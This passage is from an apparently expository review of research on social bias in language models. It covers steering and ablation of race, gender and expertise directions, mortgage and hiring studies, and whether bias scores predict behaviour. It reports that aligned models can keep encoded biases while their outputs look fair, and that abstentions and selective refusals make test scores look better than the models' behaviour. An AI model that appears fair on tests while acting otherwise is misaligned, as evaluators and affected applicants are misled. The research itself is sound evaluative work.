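If steering changes a decision, later layers respond to something in the vector. If removing a direction shrinks a gap between two groups, the model probably used that direction to produce the gap. Both methods can mislead, because a vector built from names may also carry information about age or class, and removing a direction can damage the model or leave the same information in other directions.

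A bias score can also improve mainly because the model chooses "unknown" more often, as happened in *Beyond Bias Scores*. An intervention on Qwen 2.5 7B cut its BBQ score on ambiguous questions about age from 0.34 to 0.10, but the share of these questions on which the model named a person also fell, from 98 to 65 percent. On disambiguated questions, the lean towards the stereotype rose slightly, from 0.01 to 0.03. The intervention was also much stronger than ablation, since it subtracted eight times the component along the direction and so reversed the component's sign.

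### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied whether a person's gender, race or income affects how competent a model represents that person to be. They built a direction from the difference between sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". A prompt's expertise score, E, is the projection of its last token onto this direction.

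Fuentes and Mueller's causal graph treats profession, education and being an adult rather than a child as relevant to a user's expertise. It treats gender, race and socioeconomic status as irrelevant, because they shouldn't change a rational assessor's estimate once profession and education are fixed. Arrows run from the question and the user's description to E, and from E to the model's answer. They measured the answer's reading level, L, by averaging two readability formulas, assuming that a model gives more complex answers to people it represents as experts. In the terms used here, an irrelevant attribute's effect on E is an encoded bias, and its effect on L is an expressed bias.

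GPT-5 wrote 100 work-related questions for each of 20 professions. Fuentes and Mueller added a short description of the user to each, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." They collected five answers per question from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, or 10,000 answers per group from each model. The direction passed some basic checks. In nearly every profession, E was higher when the user had a relevant job than when they had an unrelated one, and adults scored higher than children. Steering towards expertise generally raised the reading level of the answers, and steering away lowered it.

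Results for the irrelevant attributes were less consistent. Gemma 2 2B had higher expertise scores for white and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma 2 9B had higher scores for low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, but users who described themselves as high-income got more complex answers in most professions, so income affected the outputs as well as the activations.

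It is unclear how reliable the race and gender differences in E are. Fuentes and Mueller write in their introduction that changing only demographic information significantly changes the activations' alignment with expertise, but in the caption to their main results they report no significant differences by gender or race. They also report differences within particular professions, but these vary in direction between professions and models, and with so many comparisons, some sizeable gaps would appear by chance.

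For the hiring task they used 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that signal a Black or white man or woman, and asked for a yes or no. Steering along the expertise direction had a large effect on the percentage of candidates hired:

| | Towards expertise | No steering | Away from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |

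An employer would want hiring decisions to depend on expertise, so these figures alone are not evidence of bias. The expertise direction carries a gender bias into hiring only if gender changes E and that change in E changes the decision. The steering experiment supports only the link from E to the decision. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the signals that influence hiring differ across groups even though hiring rates do not, but their appendix reports no significant group differences in either the signals or the hiring rates. For example, Gemma 2 2B's average expertise score was 34.91 for white women and 35.07 for white men.

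The similar hiring rates are not strong evidence of fairness either. Gemma 2 2B's rates ranged from 46.8 to 50.5 percent across the four groups, but each has a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±9 points. Comparing decisions on the same résumé under different names would detect much smaller gaps.

Steering along a direction can change a model's decisions even when that direction doesn't explain the decisions the model makes without steering. In Llama 3 8B, steering away from expertise more than halved the hiring rate, yet without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores on average than those it hired. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork, but steering away from adaptability or collaboration lowered its hiring rate only to 88.5 and 85.4 percent, respectively. Most of their directions for such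 qualities are also quite similar, so steering along one partly steers along the others.

They used strengths of 5 in the positive direction and −5 or −10 in the negative one, which means adding or subtracting several times the difference between expert and novice sentences. They report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, so part of the effect could come from disturbing the model rather than from expertise.

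### Equal mortgage approvals, different activations

In contrast, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) steered models along a direction that separates racial groups in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They wrote 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications. Each pair had the same credit score, income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and county, and differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. They gave the applications to Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, and restricted its output to A for approval or B for denial. The margin is the score for A minus the score for B, so a positive margin means approval.

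Gemma approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs. Gemma approved only the application with the white name in 12 of them and only the one with the Black name in 10 (p = 0.83). The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so this is a much more precise finding of equality than the one for hiring. The margins did not differ significantly either, and the model's decisions did depend on credit scores.

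The activations did differ. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann took the last token's activation for the Black name, subtracted the one for the white name, and averaged the differences over the pairs. The length of this average grew from about zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They interpret the growth as the model amplifying information about race, and the drop as a final safeguard that keeps this information out of the decision.

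Both changes may partly reflect changes in the overall size of the activations. The difference was about 1 percent of that size both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked, so it grew roughly in proportion to the activations. The drop at the end could also be partly due to scale, since models of this kind rescale their activations after the last layer.

Tripathy and Buckmann then added the average difference to the activations of individual applications, at strengths from 5 to 40. In a sample of 100 pairs, Gemma had approved 32 applicants with white names. Moving the activations for these applicants towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24, at a strength of 40, turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering in early or late layers had little effect. Moving denied applicants with Black names towards the white average was much less effective at producing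 approvals.

They take this asymmetry as evidence of a directional bias that tests of outputs would miss. The comparison is reasonable in principle, because a vector that simply lowers the chance of approval should turn approvals into denials when added and denials into approvals when subtracted. But the approved and denied applications may have started at different distances from the threshold. Gemma denied almost three quarters of all applications, including those with very low credit scores, and some of these denials may need a much larger intervention to overturn. Comparing approvals and denials that start equally far from the threshold would separate a racial asymmetry from this difference in distance.

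The asymmetry also reversed in Qwen 2.5 14B. This model showed similar equality in its decisions and a similar growing difference in its activations, but steering was most effective on applicants with Black names, and in later layers. Because the direction varies between models, the asymmetry is a poor guide to which group a model would disadvantage. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced no reliable changes in decisions. At the layers that responded to steering, the model assigned less than half its probability to A and B combined, so it was no longer following the instruction to choose between them, though forcing a choice of letter can make this failure look like a decision.

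The team also looked for the racial signal in individual features of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that BiasLens uses. At four layers of Gemma, they ranked features by how much their activity varied with the race the name suggested, after controlling for the financial details. None of the top features had a recognisable connection to race. The signal may be spread over many features, or the autoencoder, with about 16,000 features, may have been too small to isolate it. Without a recognisable feature for race, it is harder to tell how much of the vector represents race rather than other things that names suggest.

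### Whether the model uses the signal in ordinary decisions

The natural difference between the two groups corresponds to a strength of 1, but the steering used strengths of 5 to 40. The matched applications test the effect at its natural strength, and more completely than steering does, because changing the name affects every layer. That test found no systematic effect on approvals. A model can show no such effect and still respond to much stronger steering. Suppose the effect is proportional to the strength, and it takes a strength of 20 to overturn an approval with a margin of 2. A strength of 1 would then reduce the margin by only 0.1, enough to change the decision only for applicants who were already very close to the threshold.

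The natural effect could also be exactly zero. Suppose a later layer lowers an applicant's rating only when the score along the gender direction exceeds 20. The average texts in the example above score 7.8 and 2.8, so this never happens. Steering with α = 5 raises the average text about men from 2.8 to 27.8 and lowers the rating, through a mechanism that real inputs never activate. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, warn that interventions can activate such hidden pathways and appear to confirm a hypothesis about the model's normal behaviour. Unnatural activations can also be harmless, if what is unusual about them does not affect later layers.

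Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how much a steering vector's effect can depend on its length. They steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the natural change in activations between a prompt with correct examples of the task and one with scrambled examples. At full length, they produced 54 and 82 percent of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and all later ones. At the natural length, they produced 0.7 and 1.7 percent. The experiments covered one task and one layer per model, and neither task involved bias, but they show that a vector can have a large effect when magnified and almost none at its natural length.

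A rough calculation suggests that the strongest mortgage steering was also outside the natural range. Since the racial difference is about 1 percent of the activation's size, a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40 percent as long as the activation. If the two are at right angles, the cosine between the old and new activations is 1/√(1 + 0.4²), or 0.93. A strength of 5 would give 0.999. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which also experimented with a Gemma 3 model, found that 95 percent of pairs of natural activations at the same position had cosines of at least 0.997, and kept its interventions above 0.99. The two experiments used different tasks and positions, so this comparison is only approximate.

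Tripathy and Buckmann support their interpretation with two further tests. One is a placebo that repeats the analysis with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter and changed far fewer decisions, so the racial vector reflects more than the fact that any two names differ. But averaging makes a placebo vector short almost automatically, because differences between arbitrary pairs tend to cancel out. The paper does not mention scaling the placebo vectors to the racial vector's length, so the racial vector may have changed more decisions simply because it was longer.

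The other test checks whether the growing difference in late layers is just noise. Tripathy and Buckmann took vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24, where the model is sensitive to steering. At a strength of 10, the vector from layer 46 turned all 32 approvals into denials, making it more effective than layer 24's own vector. This suggests that the late vectors still contain something that influences the decision, but their length could again explain the result. If the vector from layer 46 were ten times as long as layer 24's, adding it at a strength of 10 would be like adding a vector of layer 24's length at a strength of 100.

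The most useful control for both tests would be to repeat them with other vectors of the same length. Other experiments show that the result of this control is hard to predict. *CogBias* (2026), which studied cognitive rather than social biases, compared learned directions with 100 random ones and found no significant difference in how much they reduced bias for any of eight combinations of direction and model. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, however, a random direction had almost no effect on answers about age. Shih and colleagues found that Llama responded to the intended vector but hardly at all to others of equal length. Compared with its response to the intended vector, Qwen responded at least as strongly to three others, including one built for a different task, and less to a random one. For the mortgage decisions, a vector for an unrelated contrast between applicants, such as between two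 counties, would therefore be a stricter control than a random one.

The placebo and cross-layer results make it plausible that Gemma encodes a systematic difference between the groups and that later layers can respond to it. They don't show that the difference normally affects mortgage decisions, and the matched pairs are good evidence that it had little net effect with the tested prompt. Other tasks need their own matched pairs because results can differ. For example, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found that models selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men when applicants' demographics were stated outright.

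### Evidence that a model does use an association

Researchers can test whether a model uses an association by removing it and checking whether differences in the model's decisions between groups shrink. Karvonen and Marks did this for hiring, using résumés that Fuentes and Mueller later adapted. Models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to the prompt. They then applied affine edits to the race and gender directions at every layer and token, which usually reduced the gaps in open models to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5.

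This is much better evidence than a strong push that the model ordinarily uses the encoded association. The edit moves activations to a neutral point between the groups instead of far outside them, and the directions came from a separate set of artificial scenarios. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, since average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit had some side effects, including a 3.7-point drop in Gemma 3 12B's score on a general knowledge test.

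Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied two small models that were openly biased. Gemma 2B admitted 26 percent more white than Black applicants to universities in a simulated admissions task. Instead of a single direction, the researchers looked for a race subspace, a set of many directions, and swapped the contents of that subspace between applicants. If P is the projection onto the subspace, the activation of applicant t becomes:

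$$h'_t = (h_t - P h_t) + P h_s$$

Here h_s is the activation of another applicant, s. The formula keeps the part of applicant t's activation that lies outside the subspace and takes the part inside it from applicant s, so the inserted part has a size that occurs in real activations. Nguyen and Tan trained the subspace so that this swap would have the same effect on the decision as swapping the names. Replacing the part inside the subspace with an average over applicants reduced the bias in admissions by 37 to 57 percent in Gemma and by 32 percent in Llama 3.2 3B.

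The subspace has 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it could easily contain more than race. Grant and colleagues also point out that combining parts of two real activations can produce an activation that no real applicant would produce. Still, the reduction is good evidence that these models' decisions depended on information in the subspace. Gemma's subspace for admissions also helped to reduce bias in hiring, but the method could fail when Nguyen and Tan reworded the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race outright. An auditor who finds that a model uses an association under one prompt would therefore have to repeat the test on the prompts that an employer or lender uses.

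## Why aligned models show less bias than they encode

In the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann, Gemma approved Black and white applicants at nearly equal rates, although its activations for the two groups differed. Alignment training can produce this difference between outputs and activations because it rewards a model for what it writes. The model can learn to write fairer answers and still keep the association that produced the old ones. Some researchers regard the remaining association as a hidden risk, while others argue that a model has to know a stereotype to avoid acting on it.

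### How an answer can change while the association stays

For the nurse prompt, the imaginary model's scores were 3 for "she" and 1 each for "he" and "they". Suppose alignment training raises the score for "they" to 5 and changes nothing else. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities become:

| | "she" | "he" | "they" | "she" minus "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
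| **After** | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

"She" is still 7.4 times as likely as "he", although a tester who looks only at the text would find that most of the bias has gone. Training could instead have moved the scores for the two words closer together. A rater who dislikes assumptions about nurses would approve of either change, so the reward does not particularly encourage weakening the association.

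The two changes have different effects on later tasks. If a later request makes "they" awkward, its score may drop again, and the model will produce "she" and "he" in the old proportions.

### Measuring both kinds of bias with the same prompts

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Earlier studies had usually measured encoded and expressed bias with different prompts, which makes the two hard to compare. Bouchouchi and colleagues used the same neutral sentences for both, such as "My friend is a nurse". They combined six ways of referring to a person with 14 professions, 16 sports, and four categories with no obvious link to gender (months, languages, diseases and colours).

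To measure expressed bias, they had each model continue every sentence ten times, which gives 60 continuations per profession. A larger Llama model labelled each continuation female, male or neutral, going only by explicit signs such as pronouns. If n_F, n_M and n_N are the three counts for a profession e, its score is:

$$\text{bias}(e)=\frac{n_F-n_M}{n_F+n_M+n_N}$$

The score runs from −1 (always male) to 1 (always female). The polarisation of a whole category measures how far its N members lie from their own average, μ:

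$$\text{Bias}_{\text{pol}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e}\frac{|\text{bias}(e)-\mu|}{1+|\mu|}$$

Suppose a category contains only nurses, at 0.80, and electricians, at −0.90. The average is −0.05 and both professions lie 0.85 from it, so the polarisation is 0.85/1.05, or 0.81. Subtracting the average removes any general tendency to write "he" or "she", so a model that made everyone male would have a polarisation of zero. Researchers should therefore report the average too.

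For encoded bias, they built a gender direction v at each layer from pairs such as "woman" and "man", using a difference of averages adjusted for how much the pairs vary. They projected the activation h of each sentence's last token onto this direction and averaged over the six ways of referring to a person. The latent polarisation is the spread of these projections across a category, divided by the average length of the activations:

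$$s(e)=\text{mean}(h\cdot v)\qquad\qquad S_{\text{latent}}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of } s(e)}{\text{mean}\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

Dividing by the length corrects for the growth of activations in later layers. As a baseline, the team repeated the calculation with 200 random directions and took the range of the middle 95 percent of results. The four unrelated categories are a stricter control, and their latent scores were about as low as those for random directions.

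### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then trained each model further on more than 12,000 examples from GenderAlign, WinoBias, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ, all rewritten as prompts with suitable answers. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following stayed about the same. The developers had already given all three models alignment training, so the experiment shows the effect of extra training against gender bias on an aligned model, not the difference between an aligned model and a raw one.

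Before this training, Llama's continuations about nurses and secretaries almost all referred to women, and those about electricians and butchers almost all referred to men. The training moved the score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17, which means that the excess of men over women in the 60 continuations fell from 54 to about ten. The improvement was smaller in Mistral. A suitable instruction could bring back much of the suppressed bias, and ablating the gender direction removed most of it again.

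A score of −0.17 can come from 10 male continuations and 50 neutral ones, or from 35 male and 25 female ones. In the first case, the model still never describes a woman electrician. The team deliberately scores neutral text and an even split the same way, but the difference matters when judging whether the association has weakened. They describe the new continuations as generally more neutral, which suggests that part of the change resembles the boost for "they" in the example above.

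Fine-tuning reduced encoded bias less than expressed bias. In Llama, the latent polarisation of professions and sports moved towards the random baseline but stayed above it. Because encoded bias did fall, the paper's title slightly overstates the result. The order of the professions hardly changed, and the fine-tuned model's latent scores matched the original model's expressed bias about as well as the original latent scores had. These are rank correlations over only 14 professions, so even a value of 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

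Bouchouchi and colleagues also ablated the gender direction in the original Llama at every layer and token. Polarisation for professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08, about the same level as after fine-tuning. They conclude that the model uses the encoded associations when it writes. That is plausible, but a direction built from "she" and "he" probably also carries the information needed to choose any gendered pronoun. Without that direction, a model might fail to write "she" even after "My sister is an electrician". Polarisation would then fall no matter where the model stored the link between jobs and gender. Testing the ablated model on such sentences would help separate the two explanations.

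### Why the bedtime stories stayed biased

The team repeated the experiment with two more realistic tasks about the same 14 professions, writing short reading texts for English learners and writing bedtime stories. Fine-tuning cut Llama's polarisation on the reading texts from 0.28 to 0.08 but did not reduce the bias in the bedtime stories.

The published examples suggest that fine-tuning may have mainly taught Llama to avoid mentioning gender, which would help least where gender is hard to avoid. Before fine-tuning, a reading text about a librarian was about a woman called Emily. Afterwards, the text described what librarians do and called them "they". A bedtime story usually needs a main character with a name and a pronoun, and the nurse in the story was a woman both before and after fine-tuning. Counting only the gendered texts before and after training would test this explanation.

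The study covers 14 professions, treats gender as either female or male, and uses only English. In languages such as French, a sentence like "My friend is a nurse" usually reveals a gender, so the method would need new prompts. Bouchouchi and colleagues point out that other groups may not lie along a single direction in the activations.

### Refusals and "unknown" answers

Many bias tests give a model full marks for declining to choose. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) compared 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families on more than a million prompts. They concluded that instruction tuning, the part of alignment training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduces bias mainly by making models abstain.

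For each pair of original and tuned models, they counted the ambiguous BBQ questions on which the original named a group and the tuned version answered "unknown". They define the flip rate as this count divided by the number of questions on which the original named a group. However, the published rates divide by all the questions, including those where the original already answered "unknown". The paper also gives the share of answers that stayed the same, which makes an approximate correction possible. On gender, the rates become:

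| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 73% | about 99% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 42% | about 70% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 9% | about 44% |

The correction strengthens the main conclusion but weakens the secondary conclusion that Gemma models rely on abstention far more than Llama 3 models do. Llama 3 70B's published rate is low partly because the original version rarely guessed.

A model can abstain more often and still get a higher bias score. Llama 3.2 3B switched from a group to "unknown" on about half of the ambiguous questions, but its average score rose from 12.0 to 15.7 on a scale from −100 to 100. Jeong and colleagues also used UnQover, a benchmark whose questions offer two groups and no "unknown" option. Models that had abstained on BBQ often favoured one group on UnQover, and small models in particular favoured the stereotypical answer. Some heavily aligned models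 still refused to choose.

Jeong and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to test whether tuning had changed the models internally. CKA compares how two models arrange the same prompts in their activations, and a value of 1 means that the arrangements match apart from rotation and scale. They compared each layer of the original models with the same layer of the tuned versions and found average values above 0.94. They infer that tuning suppresses stereotypes instead of removing them.

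CKA is too coarse to support that inference by itself. If activations varied equally along 100 directions and training erased only the one that encodes gender, CKA would still be √0.99, or about 0.995. The latent scores in Bouchouchi's study are better evidence because they measure the gender direction specifically.

Abstaining is the correct response to BBQ's ambiguous questions, whatever associations the model has. It is a mistake on the disambiguated questions, and a model that often abstains on them is less useful without being fairer. Jeong and colleagues therefore recommend reporting abstention separately from the direction of the answers a model does give.

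In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) define silenced biases as preferences between groups that a model would express in answer to a direct question if it did not refuse. A test that treats refusals as fair can't detect these biases, and a model that refused every question would pass it. They tested ten models on questions that alignment training usually leads them to refuse. When the models did answer, every model family favoured some groups over others. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, picked liberals as the likely students at a prestigious university 4.6 times as often as it would have if it chose evenly between groups. These answers show which preferences refusals can conceal, but they are limited evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, where they would normally refuse.

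Models may also refuse selectively. *Redirected, Not Removed*, a study from the company Enkrypt AI (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), asked seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to fill in blanks with the name of a group. On race, the models refused 13.6 percent of prompts with a negative description but only 3.4 percent of those with a positive one. On caste, the figures were 8.7 and 1.0 percent. So a model may decline to call a lower caste polluted but still call a higher caste pure, which conveys much the same ranking.

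The same study suggests that refusals don't always hide much bias. Its abstract describes models as countering stereotypes when asked directly. But when the models had to decide which group should receive authority or resources, they refused only 16.1 percent of the time, and 98.0 percent of the remaining answers followed the stereotype.

### When "black" and "white" are read as colours

A safeguard can also fail because nothing in the prompt triggers it. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training on 9,232 prompts. The explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that "black" is related to negative words, guilt or weapons. The implicit ones, adapted from the word association test by Bai and colleagues, asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The table gives the share of biased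 answers:

| | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit prompts** | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| **Implicit prompts** | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment training nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the word pairings more stereotyped. To find out why, the team turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took its activations for "black" and "white" from the word association prompts and inserted them into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how much the probability of each answer changed:

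$$r_{\text{blind}}=\Delta P(\text{colour})-\Delta P(\text{race})$$

A positive score means that the activations favour the answer "colour". The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as with a prompt that explicitly described the words as colours (0.189). With names typical of Black and white Americans, the score was −0.345, so the model could still represent race when the context made it clear. The version without alignment training scored close to zero in every case. Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment training ties the safeguards to the concept of race, so they don't activate when the model treats "black" as a colour.

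They tested this by making the 8B model more likely to interpret "black" and "white" as race. Replacing the activations for those words with ones from a text about race lowered implicit bias from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that used the words in a racial sense lowered it to 42.4 percent, slightly below the unbiased value of 50. Explicit bias also fell, from 61.1 percent to between 0.5 and 15.1 percent, depending on which layers the team trained. Training only the early layers reduced implicit bias about as much as training all of them and caused fewer unhelpful answers.

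If the model treats the words as colours, linking "black" with guilt may reflect colour symbolism in English rather than an association with Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging text that people will read, but it doesn't measure how the model treats Black people. The prompts with names are better evidence of that. On those prompts, the aligned 70B model gave the stereotyped answer 38.5 percent of the time, so it leaned slightly against the stereotype.

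Fine-tuning could have reduced the stereotyped pairings by teaching the model to interpret "black" and "white" as races or by teaching it to talk about discrimination. One training answer, for example, said that Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of bias, which teaches both. The experiments also used only Llama 3 models and one ambiguous pair of words.

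### Alignment training can also increase bias

Alignment training doesn't always reduce expressed bias. In a hiring study, Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after alignment. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396 percent, the advantage for Black applicants by 413 percent, and the penalty for disabled applicants by 152 percent.

Part of this increase probably reflects a better grasp of the task. Before alignment, the models gave almost no weight to qualifications either, and alignment increased that weight by 235 to 352 percent. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the penalty for disability shrank, while the advantages for women and Black applicants grew somewhat. The same problem affects the comparison by Sun and colleagues, because a model with results close to 50 percent on both kinds of question may be following the instructions badly.

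The training data may explain why disabled applicants fared worse. In Olmo 3's published alignment data, Wang and colleagues found that examples supporting equality for disabled people were 34 percent rarer than those for gender and 40 percent rarer than those for race. The raters' implicit biases could also contribute, since *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that people may pass on such biases when a developer trains a model on their preferences. In models that process images as well as text, *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) traced an asymmetry in gender associations to pre-training and found signs that alignment had amplified it.

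The training method may also affect what changes inside a model. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to three small models and used probes to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Two methods made the answers easier to distinguish, two made little difference, and two made them harder to distinguish in Llama and Qwen. One of the last two also ruined Llama's general performance, so its effect on the probes may partly reflect damage. The study concerned preferences in general, but it suggests that some kinds of alignment training may alter social associations more than others.

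### Hidden risk or ordinary restraint

Leftover associations could still matter because suppression may be fragile. A new task, an unusual prompt or further training could bring the bias back, and an employer who had seen only good test results would not expect it. Jeong and colleagues therefore want developers to change the internal representations directly, for example by training on pairs of texts that differ only in the group they mention. The bedtime stories support this concern, because the model produced a stereotyped nurse even though nobody had attacked it.

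In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of their paper on word embeddings, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued that a system learning from human culture will always learn some prejudice. They thought developers should compensate for it, since it can't be eliminated entirely. They also argued that prejudice differs from other learned regularities only in its harmful consequences, so no algorithm can find and delete it without knowledge of the society concerned.

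In a blog post, Bryson (2016) raised two objections to deleting learned associations. Someone would have to choose the new norms, possibly a technology company, and people might find it harder to understand a system whose words no longer carry their ordinary associations. Bryson compared models with children, who may pick up biases from language but can also learn an explicit rule that everyone matters equally.

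A model without these associations would be worse at some worthwhile tasks, such as recognising a sexist joke or explaining why an advertisement offended people. Knowledge of a stereotype can also look like bias in a test. Kumar and colleagues counted "Brahmin" as a stereotyped answer to a sentence about who "was considered pure and sacred". That answer correctly describes traditional beliefs about caste, and a model can give it without sharing them.

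The results of Sun and colleagues are the best experimental support for this second view, because making the model more aware of race reduced its bias. They show that the model needs to recognise when a safeguard applies, which it could not do without a concept of race. They don't show that keeping an association is harmless.

Both views are compatible with a model knowing that most nurses are women and not marking down a man who applies for a nursing job. They differ on how far to trust a model that shows this restraint. If it has learned a general rule, its decisions should stay fair in tasks very unlike its training. Fairness did not carry over to the bedtime stories, but the extra training there used about 12,000 examples, mostly from bias benchmarks. Broader training might teach a more general rule, and testing this would require tasks the developers left out of the training data.

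Measuring the bias that remains encoded can't replace those tests. After fine-tuning, the latent polarisation in Bouchouchi's study was still well above the random baseline for both the reading texts and the bedtime stories. An auditor with only those measurements would have had little reason to expect that the reading texts would improve and the stories would not.

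## Do bias scores predict what models do?

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) write in *Bias in Language Models* that standard tests are still the main way to assess bias in language models. They note that Google and Anthropic have both presented a lower BBQ score as an improvement over earlier models. That makes sense only if a model with a lower score also behaves more fairly in other tasks. Researchers have tested this assumption since 2020, usually by checking whether two kinds of bias score rise and fall together. Some found almost no correlation, while others found correlations above 0.9.

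### Word vectors and early language models

The question first arose for word vectors, which developers fed into other systems. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 conference papers from that year that used WEAT or its sentence version, SEAT. Caliskan and colleagues had designed WEAT to show that word vectors contain human-like associations, but other researchers came to treat its effect size as a predictor of bias in any system built on the vectors.

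To test the forecast, the team made some sets of word vectors more stereotyped and others less, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart. They then trained hundreds of systems on these sets and compared each system's bias with the WEAT score of its vectors. Some systems worked out which person a pronoun refers to and were tested on WinoBias. Others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. A system counted as biased if its precision or recall differed between groups, for example if it caught more of the hateful tweets about men than of those about women.

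No correlation held in all conditions. The clearest link was in the pronoun task, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias for word2vec vectors but none for fastText vectors. For recall in English hate speech, the correlation was positive when the team altered the finished vectors and negative when they altered the training text. Gender bias in Spanish hate speech showed no positive correlation in any condition.

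The pronoun task may have correlated best with WEAT because WEAT and WinoBias both use words for careers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists taken from the tasks themselves. The correlations with WinoBias rose to moderate or high, but those with the hate speech task stayed close to zero. WEAT was not a safe substitute for testing a task directly even when the two correlated well, because vectors with a WEAT score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

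Calculating a bias score and a behaviour score from the same sentences can also produce a correlation between them. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure of encoded gender bias that had correlated strongly with biased behaviour when researchers calculated both from the same dataset. When the measure was calculated from WinoBias instead, it accounted for 2.5 percent of the variation in behaviour (r² = 0.025). Anyone forecasting bias in a new task also has to calculate the measure from a different dataset, because the task's own data are not yet available.

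*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) extended the question to 19 early language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. It compared two measures of association with four measures of toxicity or sentiment, for gender, race and religion. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive.

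Part of the problem was that the measures concerned different things. One of them, a version of WEAT for language models, measured how strongly groups were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words, but three of the four outcomes concerned toxicity. When the team replaced these words with toxic and non-toxic ones, eight of the nine correlations with toxicity rose and the ninth stayed the same. The correlation with toxic text about gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Correlations with sentiment fell for gender and race, as one would expect if matching the measures matters. Other adjustments did little. Comparing the same racial groups in both tests raised one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19, but this change could easily be due to chance because only 12 of the models could do the text-generation task.

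Cao and colleagues summarised each model by the variance of its scores across groups, which discards the direction of the bias. A model that is most negative about Muslims can have the same variance as one that is most negative about Christians. Their correlations therefore measure whether models with more unequal scores on one measure also have more unequal scores on another, but not whether the same group is at a disadvantage on both.

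Many measures of association are also incompatible with one another, and they depend heavily on the sentence template, the word list and the choice of vector, as Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. They also point out that developers at the time usually trained a language model further for each task, on new data that could add biases. Even a perfect measurement of the original model could not detect those added biases.

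### Standard tests against bedtime stories

Lum and colleagues extended the question to modern models that need no further training for each task. Their standard test gives a model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In the three more realistic tasks, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a profile of an imaginary user of a product, or a short text for someone learning English. All the tests cover the same 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men.

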